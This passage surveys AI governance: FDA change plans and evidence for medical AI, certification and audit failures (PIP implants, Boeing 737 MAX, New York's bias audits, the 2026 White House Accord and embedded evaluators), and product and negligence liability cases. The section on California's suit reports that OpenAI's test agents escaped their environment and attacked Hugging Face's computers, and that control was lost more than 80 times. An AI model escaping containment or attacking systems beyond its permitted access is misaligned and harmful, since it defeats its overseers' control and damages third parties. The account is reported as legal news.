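A manufacturer normally needs a new clearance if it changes a medical device in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This requirement is awkward for AI, which developers may want to retrain several times a year. In 2022 the U.S. Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits this plan with the device and, if the FDA approves it, can make the changes it describes without applying again.

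According to FDA guidance, a plan lists the specific changes, sets out how the manufacturer will develop and test each one, and assesses their benefits and risks, including how the changes might affect each other. The maker of an eye-screening program, for example, might plan to retrain it on photographs from a new type of camera. The test protocol could require the new version to detect at least 85% of diseased eyes in images not used in training. A version that failed would not go on sale. The plan could not cover adding glaucoma detection, because that would change the program's intended use.

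The protocol should compare each new version of the program with the original as well as the previous one, because small losses that go unnoticed could add up over several versions. For example, if a test set contains 300 diseased eyes and the program detects 87% of them, the margin of error is about four percentage points either way, so a loss of one or two points would be hard to notice. The law has a similar safeguard for predicates. A competitor that wants to show equivalence must compare its product with the version the FDA reviewed, not with one the manufacturer later changed under its plan.

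Under the EU's AI Act, a provider does not need a new conformity assessment for later changes that it described in its first one, because they do not count as substantial modifications.

These plans suit changes that a manufacturer can foresee and test, but they offer less protection against side effects nobody thought to look for. For example, Waymo's August 2025 release changed how its cars predicted other road users' behaviour. A protocol would have caught the problem with stopped school buses only if it had included tests with them.

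### How good is the evidence?

In *How Medical AI Devices Are Evaluated*, Wu and colleagues (2021) read the public summaries for 130 AI devices that the FDA authorised between 2015 and 2020. For 126 of them, the summaries described only retrospective studies, which run the software on old patient data. Such studies can measure accuracy but cannot show what doctors will do with the result. For 93 devices, the summaries did not report testing at more than one site, even though software that works well on one hospital's scans can do worse on another's.

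In *Not All AI Health Tools with Regulatory Authorization Are Clinically Validated*, Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues (2024) found no published clinical validation for 226 of 521 devices, about 43%. Only 22 had been tested in a randomised trial. Both teams worked from public documents, and manufacturers may have given the FDA more than it published. Doctors and hospitals choosing between products also have to rely on the public record.

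Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 authorised devices with the FDA's recall records. They found 182 recalls, involving 60 devices. Errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common cause, accounting for 109 recalls. About 43% of all recalls came within a year of authorisation. Devices without reported clinical validation tended to have more recalls, but this association does not show that the lack of validation caused them. The recalls also include faults in scanners and other hardware, so they do not measure how often the AI itself fails.

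A device with no recalls may still be unsafe. Lee and colleagues found that publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but had more than 90% of the recalls. One possible reason is that these companies sell to more hospitals, so more people can notice a fault.

Recalls also miss products that work as described but do not help. The FDA approved the first computer-aided detection software for mammograms in 1998, and most American clinics came to use such software. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman et al., 2015) compared about 496,000 mammograms read with the software and 130,000 read without it. Radiologists found 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without it. The difference was too small to show that the software did harm, but there was no sign of a benefit after years of widespread use.

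Newer software has done better in a much stronger test, a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women. Hernström and colleagues (2025) found that AI-supported screening detected 29% more cancers than the usual reading by two radiologists and reduced the number of readings by 44%. Manufacturers can produce this kind of evidence for medical AI, but the FDA does not require it for most devices.

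Some medical software never reached the FDA. Epic included a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in its electronic health records software, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it without FDA clearance. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) reports that, across about 38,000 hospital stays in Michigan, the tool missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. The hospital's own doctors did the study, and no regulation would have required anyone to do it.

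### Devices built on language models

American law defines a medical device by its intended use. A language model sold to diagnose illness is therefore a device, but the same model sold as a general assistant usually is not, even if many people ask it about their symptoms. When OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health in January 2026, for example, it said the product was not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

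Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated Large Language Models Produce Medical Device-like Output*, gave two popular models medical scenarios and instructed them to stay within the FDA's criteria for decision support that does not count as a device. Both models still gave advice of the kind the FDA regulates, especially in emergencies. A disclaimer can therefore keep a product outside the rules even if the product still gives such advice.

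Regulators have been more cautious about products that openly claim a medical purpose. The FDA had not authorised any mental-health devices based on generative AI when one of its advisory committees discussed them in November 2025. In Europe, Prof. Valmed obtained a CE mark in 2025. It uses a language model to answer doctors' questions from a selected set of medical sources. Limiting the users and sources gives an assessor something definite to examine, but it also makes the product much narrower than the chatbots most patients use.

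### Which features made regulation work?

Regulation worked best when a company had given its AI a definite task. Researchers could compare IDx-DR's answers with those of human experts, and California could bar Waymo from freeways without shutting down its whole service. Epic's tool had an equally specific task and could have been assessed too, but nobody required the company to submit it.

Car regulators also found harm easier to count than medical-device regulators did. A crash leaves damage and often video, and operators know how far their cars have driven. A missed tumour may not be discovered until years later, and the patient may never learn that software read the scan. Babic and colleagues examined the FDA's adverse-event reports for about 950 AI devices in *A General Framework for Governing Marketed AI/ML Medical Devices* (2025) and judged the reporting system inadequate for assessing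 the devices' safety. The FDA could learn from car regulators by requiring manufacturers to report how many patients their software has assessed as well as how many errors they know about.

A maker's control over its product mattered as much as its legal responsibility. Tesla was responsible for Autopilot, but drivers could turn off part of the fix. Waymo could update its whole fleet in under two weeks. Medical-device makers have less control because their software's accuracy depends on each hospital's scanners and staff, and the makers may never find out what happened to the patients.

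Regulators were most effective at stopping a product when the company needed permission to keep operating. California restricted Waymo's permits within days of the November freeway incidents, while NHTSA took a year to open its inquiry into the school-bus remedy, partly because NHTSA has to establish that a defect exists, whereas a permit-holder has to satisfy the state that its cars are safe. California's quick action may have increased the risk to some passengers who switched to ordinary taxis, if Waymo's cars are safer overall than human drivers on freeways. Nobody has published enough freeway data to tell whether they are.

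Crash reports alone would not have revealed the school-bus problem, because Waymo's cars hit nobody. Waymo's own monitoring found the first case, and the Austin school district documented 19 violations using bus cameras it had installed to catch human drivers.

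## Can certificates and audits be relied on?

Regulators cannot examine every product, so they often accept a certificate or audit report from someone else. The EU relies on notified bodies, the FAA relies partly on aircraft manufacturers' own employees, and in September 2026 the White House persuaded six AI companies to hire outside auditors. The value of such a document depends on what the assessor examined and how free they were to report a problem.

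### What a certificate covers

| What the assessor examines | Example | What the assessor can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The product's performance | A water test on a finished boiler | Conditions that the test left out |
| The design | FAA approval of a new aircraft model | Units that differ from the approved design |
| The management system | ISO 9001 or ISO/IEC 42001 | A bad product from a well-documented process |

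ISO/IEC 42001, the best-known standard for AI certificates, covers only a company's system for managing AI. The company must assess the risks of its AI, make someone responsible for them, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. The certifier reads documents, interviews staff and samples records, then normally returns each year for three years. The company decides which of its activities the certificate covers. The standard sets no maximum error rate, so a company that tolerates errors in 5% of cases and one that tolerates them in 0.1% can both obtain a certificate if they follow their own procedures. The certificate is still of some use to customers, because a company with no procedure for handling incidents will probably handle them badly.

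Some newer schemes also test the AI. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes one that combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1. SOC 2 is an accountant's report on a company's internal controls, and AIUC-1 is a certificate that involves quarterly technical tests of AI agents. These tests give customers some evidence about performance, within the usual limits of testing.

A design certificate could in principle suit AI better than it suits hardware, because copies of a model are identical, while implants from the same factory can differ. An assessor who has examined one copy of a model has examined them all. But the certificate may no longer apply once the developer updates the model.

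### The PIP breast implants

Between 300,000 and 400,000 women received silicone breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). PIP's notified body, the German firm TÜV Rheinland, had certified the company's quality system and examined the design file, which specified a medical-grade gel. PIP filled most of its implants with a cheaper industrial gel instead.

TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, according to the EU Court of Justice's judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017). PIP's staff hid the evidence before the inspectors arrived. In those ten years TÜV Rheinland never looked at the company's business records or had any implants examined. One of the women argued in court that delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud. Surgeons eventually reported an unusual number of ruptures, and French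 government inspectors discovered the industrial gel in March 2010. A British government review later found that PIP implants were two to six times as likely to rupture as other brands, but found no evidence of long-term harm to health.

TÜV Rheinland said, correctly, that PIP had deceived it too, but an assessor who announces every visit and sees only what the client chooses to show is easy to deceive. The Court of Justice held that EU law at the time did not generally require notified bodies to make unannounced visits, test devices or read business records. They had to investigate further only if they had evidence that something was wrong. In 2021 a Paris appeal court nevertheless found TÜV Rheinland negligent.

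The EU has since changed the rules. Notified bodies must now visit medical device manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and test samples. For the highest-risk devices, they must also check, where appropriate, that the quantity of material a manufacturer has bought matches the quantity in its finished products. Authorities now examine the notified bodies more strictly too. But the manufacturer still chooses its notified body and pays the fees.

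### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An assessor who fails a client may lose it to a more lenient competitor. Nobody has shown that this affected TÜV Rheinland's work for PIP, but an experiment in India shows how large the effect can be. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied 473 factories in Gujarat that were required to have private pollution audits. When factories hired their own auditors, as was usual, the auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke. According to independent measurements, 59% did.

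For about half the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less. The researchers made these changes together, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the payment method. It does show that private auditors can do honest work when the client does not control their income and someone checks their results.

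### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA lets some employees of aircraft manufacturers approve parts of a design on its behalf. Boeing had roughly 1,500 people in this role, and the FAA office that supervised them had about 45. The U.S. Transportation Department's inspector general (2020) found that the FAA at first delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and had delegated 79 of 91 by November 2016.

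The aircraft had new software, called MCAS, that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated the plane was pointing too steeply upwards. MCAS relied on a single sensor. During development, Boeing increased how far the software could move the horizontal tail with each activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and key FAA staff did not fully understand what the software could now do. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

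Boeing already had evidence of the danger. The House of Representatives' transportation committee (2020) found that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this test but did not tell the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of such employees reported undue pressure. They understood the aircraft better than most outsiders could, but Boeing decided their pay and promotion.

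An official advisory committee concluded in January 2020 that the delegation system was effective overall. Accident rates had fallen for decades while the system was in use, and the FAA would struggle to hire enough specialists to replace it. The U.S. Congress therefore reformed delegation in December 2020 instead of abolishing it. The FAA must now approve the employees who act on its behalf, and manufacturers may not interfere with their work. The FAA must also review critical design features before delegating them, and manufacturers must disclose more about systems like MCAS. The FAA had already taken back the final inspection of each new 737 MAX, and it returned part of that work to Boeing in September 2025.

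The reforms did not remove the conflict of interest. In 2024, an expert panel ordered by Congress reported that Boeing's new arrangements still made retaliation possible, particularly through decisions about salaries and furloughs.

A month before that report, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because Boeing had not refitted the bolts that held it in place. In *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer argues that ordinary rules and oversight should catch such a mistake. They work less well for the judgements that extreme reliability depends on, such as whether a new design is only a "light modification" of an old one. No rule can define "light modification" precisely, so an outside auditor cannot fully enforce the rule. Auditors of AI models will face the same problem whenever a developer describes an update as minor.

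### New York's bias audits

New York City has the best-studied audit law for AI. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year, to publish a summary of the audit and to notify applicants.

The audit centres on a figure called the impact ratio. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law.

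Few employers have published audit reports. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found 116 audits in 44 reports, which covered only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue.

These figures do not show how many employers broke the law, because the law applies only if a tool replaces human judgement or "substantially" assists it, for example by counting for more than any other factor. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet this test, so two companies can use the same software and only one may need an audit. An outsider who finds no report cannot tell whether the employer has ignored the law, considers itself exempt or uses no such tool. Wright and colleagues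 call this "null compliance". They also point out that employers have a financial reason to avoid an audit. The maximum fine is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a published audit could help applicants bring a much more expensive discrimination case.

The published audits have weaknesses too. Nearly all the ratios Wright and colleagues found were above 0.8, but employers with bad results may have chosen not to publish them. Many applicants also don't state their sex or race. If, in the example above, another 50 women had applied without stating their sex and the tool had advanced 10 of them, the true ratio would be 0.67 instead of 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often hide a ratio below 0.8. Some audits also used test data in place of real applicants' records.

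Auditors often cannot get better data because most employers rent their software, and neither the employer nor its auditor can normally examine the vendor's model or training data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) notes that the city's rules do not specify how auditors should get access to the algorithm, what evidence they should collect or how they should interpret it.

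The city rarely checked the results. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department relied on complaints, yet 75% of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, whose consultancy sells such audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

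All 32 companies had already published an audit, so the review could not find any that had wrongly failed to publish one. The department said it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It fully accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations, including handling complaints better and using the city's technical experts more. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, even though a rejected applicant may not know that software was involved.

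The law has made public some information that employers would otherwise have kept private, but Wright and colleagues conclude that nobody can tell whether it has reduced discrimination. A stronger version could require every employer to declare which tools it uses, collect the audits in a public register and give auditors access to the vendor's system.

### Private auditors with a government licence

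In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that governments decide what outcomes they want and license private AI regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to choose one of these regulators and follow its rules. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that missed the targets. Hadfield and Clark argue that private firms could hire experts and revise their rules faster than a government agency.

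Certification can also be voluntary. As first proposed in 2025, California's SB 813 would have given developers some protection from lawsuits if they obtained a certificate from a licensed body. The bill did not become law that year.

One objection is that AI companies would choose the most lenient regulator. Supporters reply that a lenient regulator would risk its licence, and that in the voluntary version all its clients could lose their legal protection at once. That risk would give clients a reason to avoid a careless regulator. But a government might hesitate to impose such a disruptive penalty, especially if only two or three firms could do the work.

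Critics also doubt that anyone can yet certify advanced AI reliably. Licensing works best when the government can measure the outcome, as it can with factory smoke. It cannot easily measure the probability of a rare disaster, so a bad private regulator could keep its licence for years before anything went wrong. Protection from lawsuits would make this worse by weakening a company's reason to look for dangers the certifier had not thought of. A possible compromise is to limit the protection for very large harms. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could do more to protect AI companies than people.

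A licensing scheme could avoid part of the problem by assigning auditors to companies, as the researchers did in Gujarat. This would remove some of the competition that Hadfield and Clark want, but competition for clients also rewards auditors for being lenient.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which now includes Elon Musk's xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight. Each company should have internal controls on its most advanced models, a team that checks those controls, an external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether they work, and an independent committee of the board that receives the reports.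 The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding.

The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for the controls by 31 December. They are due to have "minimum internal standards" for the controls by 31 January 2027 and aim to hold the first board review by then. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

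The auditors may therefore start work before the companies have written the standards they will be audited against. An auditor could confirm that a company follows its own rules without judging whether those rules are good enough, much as a certifier does when applying ISO/IEC 42001.

The accord also does not define who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai, whose company sells AI audits, points out that two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Another auditor argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that careful firms need rules to protect them from competitors who do the work badly. Both would profit from stricter requirements, but the evidence from Gujarat supports their concern.

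### What an auditor would need

Anthropic has published more detail than the accord requires. In October 2026 it gave six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its employees. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that evaluators inside a company can watch a model during training, follow decisions about its release and talk to staff. Such access could avoid one of the main weaknesses of the PIP inspections, in which the assessor saw only what the client had prepared.

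Auditors must be able to choose what they examine. An auditor who tests a model the company has selected also needs to confirm that customers are using the same version with the same safeguards. The auditor could check this in the company's logs, just as an auditor could have checked PIP's invoices to see which gel it was buying. Auditors should also be able to run tests without warning and repeat them after updates.

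Evaluators' independence is harder to arrange. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Yet Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and Accenture is the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither exists yet. The six companies in the accord could create a pool and let someone else assign the auditors.

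*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. A bank cannot dismiss the supervisors that regulators place in it, though Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to such supervisors.

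An auditor must also be free to publish bad news. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. But the company can require METR to remove certain sensitive details, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Some secrecy is reasonable, since a full account of a weakness could help attackers. A government agency could read the unedited report and check that the company had removed only what it needed to.

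Finally, somebody must be able to act on the findings. Under the accord, the auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board, which may have to choose between delaying a profitable model and accepting a risk to the public. The accord doesn't require the report to go to a government agency, and it gives no agency the power to stop a release because of it.

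## Who is liable when an AI system causes harm?

An injured person can ask a court to hold a company liable, which means making it pay for the harm. The prospect of liability gives companies a reason to take precautions. Most claims about dangerous products rest on negligence, product liability or both.

### Careless people and defective products

Negligence law deals with careless conduct. According to *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024), an American claimant must show that the developer owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and caused a real injury as a result. Each point must be more likely true than not. The court compares the developer with a reasonably prudent one. Not knowing a common technique is therefore no excuse, even for a hobbyist, but developers do not have to adopt research that is not yet established in practice. Courts often reject claims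 for purely financial losses.

Under product liability law, a manufacturer is strictly liable if a defect in its product injures someone, so the claimant does not have to prove carelessness. American law recognises defects in manufacturing (a boiler with a bad weld), in design and in warnings. Copies of an AI model are identical, so most claims about AI will concern its design or its warnings.

American courts have two main tests for a design defect. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect. This works for a car that accelerates by itself, but users have no settled expectation of how often a chatbot will give dangerous advice. Under the risk-utility test, the court weighs the product's dangers against the expense and drawbacks of a safer design, such as the useful answers a stricter filter would block. Many states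 require the claimant to propose the safer design. Choi points out that judges originally meant product liability to apply regardless of fault, but that tests like this have brought it back close to negligence.

### When is a precaution worth its cost?

Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known version of the cost-benefit test in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Under his version, failing to take a precaution is negligent if the precaution costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. The risk-utility test makes much the same comparison.

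Suppose a chatbot causes a $500,000 injury once in every 10 million sessions, and a $2 million safeguard would prevent all such injuries.

| Sessions | Expected injuries | Expected loss | Does the test require the safeguard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.1 | $50,000 | No |
| 40 million | 4 | $2 million | Break-even point |
| 100 million | 10 | $5 million | Yes |

A small company can therefore leave out a safeguard that a large one must include, although each user faces the same risk. The company's size matters because the safeguard has a fixed cost. It would not matter for human reviewers with a fixed cost per session. Since the expected loss is 5 cents per session, reviewers would be worth paying for at 2 cents per session but not at 6 cents, however many sessions the company handles.

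The British ALARP rule is stricter, so at 100 million sessions it could require a $7 million safeguard that Hand's test would not.

Both rules need an estimate of the probability, but there often isn't one for AI. By the 3/n rule, a developer would need about 30 million trials without an injury to show that the injury rate is below one in 10 million. Juries rarely see such a calculation anyway. After someone has been hurt, they hear experts argue about what was reasonable.

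### Does following the standards protect a company?

Following common practice is not a complete defence. In a 1932 case, a tug owner sent out boats without working radio receivers, as was common, and the barges they were towing sank in a storm. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues explain in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that the court compared the cost of a radio with the value of the lost cargo and found the owner at fault. They argue that voluntary AI standards already have some legal force, because courts can use them to decide what is reasonable.

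Choi agrees that following a good standard would be persuasive evidence of care, but not automatic proof. Breaking a safety law can be enough to establish carelessness under a rule called negligence per se. But the best-known American framework for AI risk, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, leaves the choice of measurements and thresholds to human judgement, so it gives a court little basis for judging care.

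Courts judge doctors more leniently. A doctor who follows an established school of practice has usually taken enough care, even if other doctors disagree with that school. Choi suggests that this rule may suit AI developers while their methods are changing quickly. The rule would also have protected the tug owner, though Choi expects courts could still condemn obviously unacceptable practices.

Government approval can sometimes prevent a lawsuit. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court barred most claims about medical devices that had passed the FDA's full premarket approval. The Regulatory Review's *Bridging the AI Regulatory Gap Through Product Liability* explains that devices cleared by comparison with an earlier product do not get the same immunity. Most AI medical devices are cleared this way, so patients can generally still sue the manufacturers. Under federal law, meeting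 a safety standard does not exempt a car manufacturer from liability.

Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, proposes that courts allow a claim over an approved device if the claim concerns a risk the FDA did not consider. Manufacturers would then have a reason to tell the FDA about every risk they know of, but they might list so many remote risks that the FDA would overlook the important ones.

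### The EU's new rules on defective products

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It replaces a directive from 1985, which still governs older products. The new directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into its own product is liable for the result.

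People can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to personal property and the loss of personal data. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court must consider how people could reasonably be expected to use the product and how any ability to keep learning after sale affects it.

The directive also changes who bears the risk of updates. Under the 1985 rules, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market. It can no longer use this defence if the defect comes from an update it controlled, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. For example, if a manufacturer's update makes a medical app misread doses, the manufacturer is liable even if the original version was safe. But releasing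 a better version does not by itself make the old one defective.

Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, the court can also order the company to disclose relevant documents, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if the company fails to disclose them, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, the claimant can rely on a presumption by showing that it is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

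A breach of the AI Act's high-risk rules could help a claimant once those rules start to apply in December 2027. Compliance gives the company only limited protection. The company has a defence if a legal requirement itself caused the defect, but following a harmonised standard does not qualify for this defence because such standards are voluntary.

One defence could greatly limit the directive's effect on AI. Unless a member state has excluded it, a company can avoid liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Language models are known to fail sometimes, but perhaps nobody could have found a particular rare failure before release. Courts will have to decide whether knowing about the general problem is enough to rule out the defence, or whether the specific failure must have been discoverable.

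The directive's preamble also states that information is not a product. In *Krone* (2021), decided under the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that printing harmful health advice did not make a newspaper defective. The newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A chatbot that gave the same advice might count as defective software or as a source of bad information.

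### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In *Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, Wendehorst distinguishes physical safety risks from risks to fundamental rights, such as discrimination, and from purely economic losses. The Product Liability Directive mainly covers physical harm. If a biased tool rejects a woman's job application, or an AI system manipulates a shopper into overpaying, the victim must rely on other law.

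In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made claims for harm caused by AI systems easier. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant proved that a company was at fault, courts could also have presumed that the fault caused the AI's output.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, saying it foresaw no agreement on the text and would consider whether to try a different approach. Axel Voss, who led the European Parliament's work on the proposal, objected that the withdrawal would create legal uncertainty and benefit big technology companies.

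Rejected job applicants lost less than this suggests, because EU equality law already shifts the burden of proof to the employer once there is evidence of discrimination. People with purely economic losses have no comparable help, and their chances of winning a claim depend on national law.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for talking to chatbots that play characters. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had killed himself after long conversations with one of the chatbots. Fortune (2026) reports that the claims in this and similar cases included negligence, wrongful death, deceptive trade practices and product liability.

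The companies asked the court to dismiss the case, but in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of it proceed and ruled that the app was a product for claims about its design. This product ruling excludes claims about "ideas or expressions within the app", as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. A missing age check is clearly part of the design, but a chatbot's tendency to encourage romantic attachment is harder to classify as design or expression, because developers shape what a model says through training.

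The judge also allowed a claim against Google as a component maker. Garcia alleged that Google invented the underlying model and helped integrate it into the app, according to Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*.

The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, before any jury had tested these claims. The terms were undisclosed, and the court filings contained no admission of liability. The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The ruling on products remains useful to other claimants, but it does not bind other courts, and the judge assumed that Garcia's allegations were true when making it.

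### Benavides v. Tesla

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Benavides's family and Angulo claimed that Autopilot's design was defective and that Tesla had not warned drivers adequately, while Tesla blamed McGee alone.

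In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. It awarded $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, which courts use to punish a defendant and deter others. Tesla had earlier refused to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune (2025). The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it, as Insurance Journal (2026) reports.

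Tesla's appeal was still pending in the summer of 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby, has told the appeals court that the verdict would force carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. Courts have imposed such duties at least since the tugboat case, so the objection is weaker as a statement of the law than as a criticism of letting juries design cars. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to void the verdict or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). That limit would reduce the punitive damages to about $128 million.

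The verdict shows that a driver's obvious carelessness does not always protect the manufacturer. Tesla has since settled several other cases, including one in California over a car on Autopilot that hit a parked fire engine in 2023. Before that settlement, a judge had called the name "Autopilot" misleading and allowed a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation to proceed (IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026)).

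### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and attacked the computers of Hugging Face, another AI company. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

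OpenAI replied that California was singling it out over a problem every major AI company has identified, and that it has strengthened its safeguards since the attack (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The court has not yet ruled.

The state relies on laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance (conduct that endangers the community). It can therefore ask the court to order OpenAI to change how it works, impose penalties and take away profits, without first proving how much any victim lost. But courts disagree about what counts as a public nuisance. A California appeal court applied the law to lead-paint manufacturers in 2017, while Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused to apply it to an opioid manufacturer in 2021.

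California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Foreseeability matters in negligence cases too, because a company is not usually liable for harm too remote to anticipate. Choi doubts that a developer could avoid liability by arguing that its model acted unpredictably, since releasing an unpredictable model without proper controls is itself careless.

Florida's case against OpenAI, filed in June 2026, is broader. It alleges that ChatGPT is dangerous to the public and includes claims of negligence and strict liability as well as public nuisance (PPC Land (2026)). The Florida Attorney General also wants the court to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable.

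### Should liability be the main way to control AI?

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, thinks liability law should be used to control the risks of AI, because AI companies know more about their systems than regulators do. But he argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that negligence law is too narrow. After a car crash, a court considers whether the driver was speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the danger. A court would likewise consider whether a developer had done the usual tests, but not whether the developer should have released the model at all.

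Weil would treat developing the most advanced AI like blasting with dynamite, which the law considers abnormally dangerous. Anyone who blasts must pay for the resulting harm, even if they were careful and nothing was defective. Suppose a developer expects to earn $3 million from a new model that will cause $5 million of harm despite every reasonable precaution. Negligence law might let it keep the $3 million, but under Weil's rule it would have to pay for the harm and would lose $2 million overall, which would give it a reason to wait.

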